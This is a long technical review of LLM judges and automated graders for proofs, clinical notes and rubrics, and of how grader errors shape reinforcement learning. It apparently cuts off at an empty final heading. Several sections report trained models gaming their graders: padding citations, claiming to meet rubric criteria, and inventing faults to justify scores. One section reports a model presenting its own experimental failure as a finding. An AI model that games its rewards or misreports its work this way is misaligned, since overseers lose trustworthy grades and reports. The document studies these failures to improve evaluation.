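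Changes in strictness also affect borderline work most. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared strict and lenient instructions for judging whether AI behaviour was safe. For all four judges, switching instructions reversed a larger share of verdicts on ambiguous cases than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. If the same holds for proofs, a stricter prompt that changes few grades in a test on clearly good and clearly bad work could still change many grades on borderline proofs.

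### Missing content

An omission is hard to detect because there is no incorrect sentence for a grader to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in clinical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered one fact. A judge then compared each note with the transcript of the consultation.

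The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, comparing each one's scores for the flawed and accurate versions of the same note. The accurate note scored higher in 79% to 94% of cases when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

Fox and colleagues changed what the judge checked, the form of its answer, the number of votes and the wording of the prompt. They also had an automated system rewrite the prompt. Most of these changes affected how many notes the judge flagged without making it much better at telling flawed notes from accurate ones. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection without raising false alarms, but the judge still caught only 26% of the flawed notes and flagged 12% of the accurate ones.

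Two methods that list the facts first worked better. In one, a model extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note and rates how serious omitting each would be. A judge then checks the note for each fact separately, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method lists and checks the facts within one long prompt, which the automated system had written, and gives the model room to reason. The table compares both methods with two of the ordinary judges, with $d'$ calculated from the published rates.

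| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Accurate notes flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives scores | 8% | 7% | 0.1 |
| Best ordinary judge that answers yes or no | 42% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Separate check of each fact | 25% | 3% | 1.2 |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 37% | 6% | 1.2 |

Here, unlike with the strict prompts, the graders became better at telling flawed work from sound work, but they still missed most omissions. When the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the separate checks never caught the omission and the single prompt caught only 4 of 57.

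When the judge had a list of facts but still gave one overall score, it favoured the accurate version in 63% of pairs, up from 57%. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, it did so in 79%. Averaging the verdicts made omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. On a held-out set, thresholding the average caught 8% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 21%, with the same 2% rate of false alarms.

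The researchers also used lists of facts to build the test, which could favour methods that use such lists. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because a differently written method that extracted its own facts separated the pairs about as well. On real notes from commercial products, the single prompt's threshold no longer worked and had to be reset.

A marking scheme can help a grader find omissions in a proof, as the list of facts does for a clinical note. If the scheme includes the item "proves the base case", the grader looks for that specific passage and no longer has to notice its absence without help. Nobody has tested whether separate checks recover omissions in proofs as they do in clinical notes. Proofs are also harder to write a list for, because two valid proofs may have no intermediate steps in common, whereas the transcript contains every fact the note should include.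 A grader using a list taken from one solution could fail a correct proof that uses another method.

Training graders on omissions may also help. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers on about 20,000 proofs. Some of these came from hiding key steps of a reference proof and having a model fill them in, which often left subtle omissions or unjustified transitions. On 238 human-checked proofs, the largest verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. These figures cover all types of error, so the improvement on omissions could be larger or smaller.

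### Finding a flaw but weighing it wrongly

In the proof-based course studied by Mahinpei and colleagues, teaching assistants often disagreed with each other because one had missed an error, whereas the language model often found the error but deducted more points. The judges in *RealMath-Eval*, by contrast, sometimes identified a serious error but deducted too little.

Better error detection does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a solution has one flaw for which experts deduct $d$ points. A grader notices the flaw with probability $q$ and then deducts $w$ points. Its expected absolute error is

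$$(1-q)\,d+q\,|w-d|.$$

Raising the detection rate $q$ reduces this error only if the grader's deduction $w$ is less than twice the experts' deduction $d$. Suppose experts deduct one point for the missing base case in the induction proof, and the grader deducts five when it notices the gap. If it notices 20% of the time, its average error is 1.6 points. If it always notices, its average error is 4 points. A rule that fixes the deduction at one point would reduce the first error to 0.8 points and the second to zero.

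ProofBench offers some evidence that a separate search for errors adds little once a grader has a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues had judges first decide whether a proof was correct and list its main errors, then use that list to grade it. Compared with grading in one step, the average error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini and from 1.36 to 1.30 for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. Having a judge criticise and revise its own assessment also made little difference.

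The researchers reviewed 50 cases in which ProofGrader was off by at least two points in several runs. They found that it sometimes treated a fatal error, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler problem, as a minor lack of justification. It also gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even if their central claims were false. It graded other proofs too harshly, sometimes because it counted the same flaw twice. It was too lenient about as often as it was too harsh, so shifting every score by a fixed amount would not help.

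A marking scheme can settle many of these decisions in advance. The ProofBench scheme for the olympiad problem on polynomials awards points for four steps. However, a proof with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5 points, and one that doesn't justify reducing the problem to a simpler case can earn at most 6. Smaller gaps lose one point. These limits prevent a proof from getting nearly full marks for routine steps when a crucial one is wrong, much as the rule about critical facts did for clinical notes. A good scheme should also specify whether later steps that depend on an error can earn credit, and that points are deducted only once for the same error. The physics study by Tang and colleagues suggested that such checklists may also help human graders agree.

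Explicit deductions require someone to foresee the likely flaws, and a new kind of flaw will still require judgement. They are also only as good as the convention they follow, so the scheme used to grade must match the one that produced the reference grades.

### Variation between runs

Some errors appear in one run but not the next. Grayzel ran three inexpensive judges four times on the same 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B's pass/fail verdicts agreed with the experts' on 83% to 88% of the proofs, depending on the run.

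Combining several judges can reduce this variation, but the result depends on the voting rule. The next table covers all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, 341 of which experts gave a passing grade of 6 or 7. Precision is the share of proofs accepted by the grader that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the experts that the grader also accepted. The numbers of false passes are either published or calculated from precision and recall.

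| Grader | Precision | Recall | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 0.953 | 183 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.716 | 0.889 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.815 | 0.812 | 63 |
| Majority of the three | 0.744 | 0.912 | 107 |
| All three must pass | 0.855 | 0.777 | 45 |

The majority vote made more false passes than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone because the two more lenient judges could outvote it. Requiring unanimity removed 62 of the majority's 107 false passes but also rejected 46 more proofs that experts had passed. The 45 remaining false passes were about one in seven of all unanimous passes. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have passed only about three flawed proofs, so chance agreement doesn't explain most of the 45.

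The same trade-off appeared on ProofBench, where requiring the judges to be unanimous raised precision from 0.786 to 0.887 and lowered recall from 0.819 to 0.585. The best single judge on one benchmark was the worst on the other, so a tester should choose judges by how well they perform on work similar to what they will grade.

Running one model three times gives much of the benefit of using three different models. On the 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's average agreement with the experts was 85.1% for a single run and 88.8% when a proof had to pass three runs. This rule rejects proofs that the model passes only occasionally, and it suits a lenient judge best.

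Repeated runs help less with partial credit. Taking the median of five o3 runs reduced the average error on ProofBench from 0.98 to 0.93 points and raised the share of grades within a point of the experts' from 75.5% to 77.7%. That is still well below the 87.5% for pairs of experts. Most of o3's error must therefore have been consistent from run to run.

Voting also can't settle what counts as a serious flaw. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of the proofs on which the judges' unanimous verdict differed from the experts', without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its explanations often depended on one technical decision, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A rule in the marking scheme could settle that kind of question.

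GPT-5.5 had to use the same four scores as the other judges. When it agreed with the experts that a false pass should fail, it gave the work 0 or 1, which was on average 2.9 points away from the experts' grade. Judges can thus agree with experts on pass or fail and still differ widely on partial credit. Most of the false passes had expert grades of 4 or 5, so letting judges give those scores is an obvious fix to try before adding more votes.

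### Remedies tested on partial credit

Marking schemes have the strongest evidence for improving how graders award partial credit, because both ProofBench and the RefGrader study tested them against expert grades that distinguish several levels of flawed work. ProofBench also tested strict instructions, separate error-finding and repeated runs against such grades, but their effects were smaller or mixed.

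Ospanov and colleagues tested two further remedies on partial credit. The first, MABGrader, has a model defend every possible grade before choosing one. On their olympiad solutions with planted flaws, its weighted kappa was 26% higher than ProofGrader's and its error was 14% lower. The second, fine-tuning on model-written proofs with planted flaws, improved agreement with experts. Fine-tuning on graded answers had also worked well for the Hebrew biology questions. Experts checked 50 of the model-written proofs and gave 83% of them a grade within one point of the intended one, so such proofs could be an easy source of training examples for the middle of the scale.

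The evidence for targeted prompts, unanimous voting and ProofVerifier's training comes from pass/fail verdicts. These remedies may reduce false passes without making a grader better at choosing between a 2 and a 5. The flawed clinical notes are more like near misses, since each lacked only one fact, but the judges had to flag them rather than decide how many points to deduct.

Even ProofBench has limited evidence about the middle of its 0-to-7 scale. Only 122 of its 435 proofs have grades from 2 to 5, and the comparison of o3 with and without context leaves out proofs graded 3 or 4.

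## Using the grades as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader regularly passes one kind of flawed proof, the model may learn to write that kind of proof.

### What a false pass does to a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train models to reason, compares several answers that the model has written to the same problem. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

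$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group of eight answers has two that are correct, three near misses and three that are plainly wrong. A perfect verifier gives the correct answers 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.43$, or +1.73. The table shows what changes if the verifier also passes two of the near misses.

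| Answers | Perfect verifier | Two false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Two near misses that pass | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Near miss that fails | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Three plainly wrong answers | −0.58 | −1.00 |

The two false passes now get exactly as much encouragement as the correct answers, which get less than before.

Some grading errors have no effect under this formula. A judge that adds one point to every score in a group also adds one point to the average, so the advantages stay the same. But if all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

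### Random errors and the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a theory of how much error this kind of training can tolerate. If a verifier fails a share $m$ of correct answers and passes a share $f$ of incorrect ones, the theory depends mainly on

$$J=(1-m)-f,$$

the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that passes answers at random has a $J$ of 0. On the difficult university-level proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 had a $J$ of 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a $J$ of 0.34.

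On average, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of eight, the difference is $1/0.43$, or 2.31, with the perfect verifier. With the two false passes, $f$ is one third, $J$ is two thirds, and the difference falls to 1.33.

In the idealised model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the share of incorrect answers shrinks towards zero whenever $J$ is positive. If $J$ is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if $J$ is negative, the model gets worse. Grading errors that leave $J$ above zero therefore affect how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

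To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows average accuracy on held-out problems after 1,410 training steps. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| $J$ | False passes | False fails | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
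| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. Runs with noisy verifiers were still behind those with perfect ones when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that they eventually reach the same accuracy.

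The two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3 also produced different results, with false passes doing more harm than false fails. Rad and colleagues link this to their predictions for the late stages of training, but those predictions imply the opposite, that a verifier without false fails should eventually converge faster. The formula for the early stages fits the results better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 for the verifier with only false fails and 0.68 for the one with only false passes. When correct answers are rare, false passes give many wrong answers the same reward as the few correct ones.

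In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Without added errors, standard GRPO averaged 48.4% accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Random errors added | 5% error rate | 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fails | 48.2% | 47.8% |
| False passes | 47.6% | 46.8% |

At the 10% rate, $J$ is 0.9 for both false passes and false fails, but false passes lowered the score by 1.6 points and false fails by only 0.6. The smallest differences could be due to chance, since the standard deviation between the error-free runs was about half a point. The researchers' own variant of GRPO showed nearly the same pattern, losing 1.8 points with false passes and 0.7 with false fails.

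False fails may sometimes do more damage than false passes, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues found in a study using grade-school word problems. The formula may explain why. If a model already answers 90% of problems correctly, 10% false fails reduce $J/\sigma$ to 2.3, while 10% false passes reduce it only to 3.1.

### Errors that cluster on near misses

In these experiments, every wrong answer had the same chance of passing. Real graders are more likely to pass some kinds of wrong answer than others. For example, ProofAutoGrader passed most near misses as fully correct, and step-level reward models tend to give too much credit to steps that look plausible.

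A single value of $J$ does not show this difference. Suppose 25% of a model's answers are correct, 37.5% are near misses and 37.5% are plainly wrong. The verifier passes all the correct answers and near misses and rejects the rest. Half of the incorrect answers pass, so $J$ is 0.5. If the errors were random, the theory would predict that nearly all answers eventually become correct.

This verifier rewards near misses as much as correct answers. Training will remove the plainly wrong answers, and if the ratio of correct answers to near misses stays the same, 40% of the model's answers will then be correct and 60% will be near misses. The verifier will pass all of them, including every incorrect one, so $J$ will fall to zero even though the verifier hasn't changed.

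The outcome is worse if the verifier also fails 10% of correct answers, perhaps because they use an unusual method. $J$ starts at 0.4, which still looks safe, but near misses now pass more often than correct answers, so training favours them. For near misses alone, $J$ is −0.1 from the start, so a developer should calculate $J$ separately for each common type of flawed answer.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this kind of failure more generally in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of passing answers that are flawed. The average reward is $p$, but the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 20% to 60%, the average reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

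Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that affect $q$. First, false passes (flawed answers that the grader accepts) contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of passing answers, so as they become more common, their influence grows, which can make them more common still. Second, depending on what the answers have in common, a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor false passes even more. For example, a model that learns to write in the style of a finished proof might produce convincing false proofs more readily than true ones. This second effect can also go the other way and limit false passes.

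They also prove that the training record alone isn't enough to detect the problem. The record of an accepted answer looks the same whether the answer is correct or flawed, however many answers the verifier checks. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer false passes without also losing correct answers. Some outside information about correctness is necessary, such as an audit of some accepted answers. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and they analyse a simpler form of training that does not standardise rewards within a group.

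In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, and they are most dangerous when the model can learn to produce that feature. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When a feature triggered a false pass only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

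Some systematic errors do little harm. In another study from the survey, incomplete tests for programming problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. Programs that wrongly passed did not become more common over 800 training steps.

Near misses seem likely to be among the exploitable errors, because a model that can almost solve a problem already writes them often. However, Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet covers exploitable errors under group-relative training. The experiments are also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

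### Credit for criteria that are only partly met

An answer can be partially correct even on a single rubric criterion. If a criterion requires a medical answer to name a drug and its maximum dose, an answer that names only the drug should receive no credit, but a lenient grader may give it full credit.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns to exploit such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, independently graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

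Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria, those the training grader had just begun to credit, that all three independent graders rejected. This separates mistakes that the grader was already making from what the model has recently learned. The table gives the results.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
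| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In total, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The difference would have looked smaller in a test before training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria (about twice GPT-OSS-120B's rate) and 20% of science criteria (about four times its rate).

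Across all four runs, the graders wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader treated something as stated when the answer had at most implied it. In most of the rest, the answer gave a related but different idea or was merely on the right topic. These proportions were almost the same for both graders and changed little during training, so the stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes less often.

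The grading prompt already included an instruction to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might work better, because a grader would then have to judge the drug and the dose separately. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, and splitting them would not help with ideas that an answer only implies.

Wrongly given credit affected the quality of the trained model. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training. Each result comes from a single training run.

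The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no independent graders. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. A model that has learned what the rubric requires should assign them a fairly high probability. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the independent graders' score, while the training reward kept rising. The result is compatible with the proof by Moya and colleagues because the rubric supplies outside information, and a warning sign can be useful without offering a guarantee.

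Even the strong grader could not make up for a poor rubric. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of prompts, but without it, the same judges preferred the original model's answers for 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. With training, the answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

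In an extreme case, a model earned credit by saying that it had met the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained it with rubric-based rewards. Answering one physics problem, the model claimed that its response was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a keyword search flagged about 75% of the model's answers for this kind of language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction not to credit such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. When the model instead learned from feedback on its own answers in the first stage, the search flagged fewer than 2% of answers and regrading barely changed the score.

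### An experiment with exact scores

The independent graders in the rubric study could also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the correct score for partially correct work.

The task was to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the model had to cite the ones that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation lost points for omitting relevant features and for including irrelevant ones.

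The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, then repeated the training with graders that each had one defect. The table shows each final model's exact score on rules it had not seen in training. Before training, the model scored 0.73. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | Final score | Effect |
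|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.84, 0.91 | Clear improvement |
| Language-model judge | 0.87 | Little or no harm |
| Outdated copy of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 | Little or no harm |
| Confuses similar features | 0.84, 0.81 | Little harm |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.82 | Slower improvement |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.68, 0.65 | Worse than at the start |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.71 | Almost no training signal |
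| Ignores irrelevant features (recall only) | 0.69 | Exploited by padding |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 | Exploited by padding |

The model exploited the two graders that did not penalise citing irrelevant features. It learned to cite seven or eight of the ten features, which almost guaranteed that the relevant ones were among them. One of these graders gave the model a final score of 0.94 on the held-out rules when the true score was 0.67.

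The grader that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so nearly every answer in a group got the same reward, and the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps. A verifier that checks only final answers would have the same problem once a model usually gets them right, even if the model's reasoning is still poor.

The language-model judge did well, with a final score of 0.865 compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. This is weak evidence that judges are safe for grading proofs, because the judge, a version of Claude Haiku, only had to identify which features an explanation cited. A formula then calculated the score, so the judge never had to decide how serious a flaw was. The result also comes from one judge and one run.

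Whether a grader ranked explanations correctly mattered most. The grader with outdated rules gave scores that were more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but it usually still ranked the better explanation higher. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 50% for the grader that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that checked sufficiency, and at most 5% for those with outdated rules or confused features. For the same rate of ranking errors, graders that over-scored did more damage than graders that under-scored.

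When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, over-scoring graders were again more harmful. But the sufficiency grader did much less damage this time, between 0.02 and 0.10 points instead of 0.22, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Errors that are harmless or helpful

A grading error affects training only if it changes which answers the model learns to write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to sort errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. If the average reward is 4 out of 7, giving a worthless proof 1 point instead of 0 is usually benign, because training still discourages such proofs. Errors on answers the model almost never writes also have little effect.

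The beneficial errors involve work of middling quality. Suppose a model writes a correct proof 1% of the time, a near miss 30% of the time and a worthless proof otherwise, and that the accurate rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The average reward is 0.25. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average:

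$$\text{correct: }0.01\times(1-0.25)=0.0075,\qquad \text{near miss: }0.30\times(0.8-0.25)=0.165.$$

The push towards the near miss is 22 times as strong as the push towards the correct proof, although the near miss earns a lower reward. As near misses come to dominate, the correct proof becomes even rarer, and training can stall for a very long time. Learning would be faster if the grader wrongly gave the near miss 0. The average reward would then be 0.01, so the push would be slightly negative for the near miss and positive for the correct proof.

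The result assumes that learning the near miss does not help the model learn the correct proof. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer need not hinder learning if it resembles the best one. This may apply to a proof with a dropped sign, since almost everything the model learns from it is useful for the correct proof. It is less likely to apply to a proof whose whole approach depends on a false lemma.

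Because errors differ so much in their effects, a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a language model improves when trained with it. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared every reward model's ranking accuracy with the improvement it produced. Versions of accuracy that don't count errors likely to be benign usually predicted improvement better, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Another reward model supplied the "true" scores, so the experiment did not measure improvement as people would judge it.

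Large differences in accuracy still matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a much more accurate verifier improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### When to reward partial credit

Partial credit is most useful when a model rarely produces a fully correct answer. If it succeeds 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight answers will contain no fully correct one. A verifier that accepts only fully correct answers gives every answer in those groups 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

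Partial credit can provide a signal in such a group. If three proofs deserve 6 out of 7 and five deserve 0, the three near misses have an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. The model learns to write near misses, which may be a step towards correct proofs. QED-Nano, a small open model with 4 billion parameters for olympiad proofs, was trained by reinforcement learning with rubric-based grading. This is sensible because a small model may seldom complete a difficult proof early in training.

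Partial credit is less helpful when correct answers are available. In the original group of eight, suppose a grader gives the correct answers 7, the near misses 6 and the rest 0, and every grade is accurate. The advantages are then +0.96, +0.64 and −1.28, so training encourages the near misses, whereas a strict verifier would discourage them.

Shang and colleagues tested both kinds of reward by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave a full point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the strict reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, though, the model learned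 both an easy and a hard instruction with partial credit but failed to with the strict reward, so a developer should try both rewards. A developer can also start with partial credit and raise the pass mark once correct answers become common.

Partial credit also gives the grader's random errors more influence. Suppose all eight proofs in a group are worthless and a judge gives one of them 1 point by mistake. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives that proof an advantage of +2.65, which is larger than the advantage a correct answer received in the first example. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, which prevents tiny differences from having a large effect.

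### Rewarding a verifier for sound reasons

Developers can also train the verifier itself with reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a verifier that writes an analysis of a proof and then gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details scores 0.5. At first, DeepSeek rewarded the verifier according to how close its score $\hat y$ was to the expert's score $y$:

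$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|\hat y-y|.$$

Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0.5 earns the full reward, even if it invented the fault it used to justify the score. The test by Kong and colleagues showed that GPT-5.5 can also reach the right verdict with a faulty explanation.

DeepSeek's solution is meta-verification, in which a second grader checks whether the faults in the verifier's analysis really exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek trained this meta-verifier on analyses that experts had rated. It then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that gives the right score but invents a fault to justify it earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. DeepSeek measured quality with the same meta-verifier, so part of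 the gain could come from the verifier learning to satisfy it.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, but it does not reveal faults that the verifier missed. If the verifier gives a nearly correct proof full marks and reports no faults, the meta-verifier has nothing to check. To reduce this risk, DeepSeek has the verifier analyse the same proof many times and uses meta-verification to confirm any faults it reports. The proof then receives the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, though it still cannot catch a flaw that the verifier misses every time.

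DeepSeek also rewards the proof writer for assessing its own work honestly. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and soundness of the self-assessment make up the other 24%. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the writer correctly describes its flaw, the reward is $0.76\times0.5+0.24\times1$, or 0.62. If the writer claims the proof is perfect, the reward is at most $0.76\times0.5+0.24\times0.5$, or 0.50. The writer therefore gets a higher reward for reporting the flaw, provided that the verifier also detects it.

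## Deciding which grades a person should check

A developer can't read every answer a model writes during training, and a teacher uses an automated grader partly to avoid reading every script, so people can check only some of the grades. Partially correct work seems the natural place to check, since graders are often least reliable there, but nobody knows which work is partially correct until someone has graded it.

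### How the mix of work changes the value of a pass

ProofAutoGrader labelled 92% of the fully correct olympiad proofs Correct, along with 60% of the near misses. Suppose a grader accepts work at those rates and also accepts 5% of clearly wrong work (an assumed figure). If $c$, $n$ and $w$ are the shares of correct work, near misses and clearly wrong work, then the share of accepted work that is correct is

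$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.92\,c}{0.92\,c+0.60\,n+0.05\,w}.$$

The table applies this formula to three mixes of work.

| Correct | Near misses | Clearly wrong | Work accepted | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 51% | 72% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 67% | 55% |
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 85% | 87% |

The grader and the share of correct work are the same in the first two rows. In the second, most of the clearly wrong work has become nearly right, and this alone lowers precision from 72% to 55%. Someone watching only the pass rate would see it rise from 51% to 67% and might conclude that the model was solving more problems. Near misses account for 86% of the false passes in the first row and 98% in the second.

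In the third row, most of the near misses have become correct answers, and precision is higher than in the other two rows. The danger is therefore greatest when a model can almost do a task.

Leading models may be at that stage on some professional work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard.

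A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work by the two leading models of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items. The researchers say they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why none was completed acceptably. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The October round also had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The results are good evidence that partially correct work is common on the tasks that remain difficult, but an average doesn't show how much of it was nearly right.

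The error in one of Epoch's examples would be hard for any grader to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the token budget (the limit on how much they could write) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that saw only the write-up would find a clear result supported by numbers. To notice the error, it would have to connect the missing answers with the token budget.

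### Errors that don't need checking

If the pass mark is 6, a proof that deserves a 4 fails whether it receives a 4 or a 3. Even in an exam where marks are added up, random errors of one mark partly cancel in the total, and a second expert might also have given the proof a 3. Checking that grade would take as long as checking any other and would often replace one defensible score with another.

The value of a check depends on what happens to the work afterwards. Let $q$ be the probability that an accepted piece is flawed, $s$ the probability that a person who checks it finds the flaw, $L$ the cost of using flawed work and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

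$$q\,s\,L>k.$$

Suppose a check takes half an hour and finds 90% of flaws. With the first mix of work, 28% of accepted pieces are flawed, so checking saves time if a flawed piece would take more than about two hours to fix. With the second mix, 45% are flawed and the threshold falls to about an hour and a quarter.

That change is useful, but the stakes vary much more from task to task. An error in a practice quiz may waste a few minutes of a student's time, while an omission from a clinical note could harm a patient. A hospital may need to check every note even if its grader rarely makes a false pass, while a quiz site whose grader makes many may not need to check any grades.

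A clearly wrong piece that passes may also do more harm than a near miss that passes. In the first mix, accepted near misses outnumber accepted clearly wrong pieces by six to one, so the clearly wrong pieces would cause most of the harm if each did more than six times as much damage as a near miss. In the second mix, each would have to do more than 60 times as much. But the next reader may spot clearly wrong work more easily, which would limit the damage.

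The claim that oversight matters most on partially correct work holds for pass/fail decisions when near misses are common and their flaws have serious consequences. It's a poor reason to check every middling grade. Most of the grades that need checking are passes, and a near miss that has passed looks to the user like any other accepted work.

### Sending middling scores to a person

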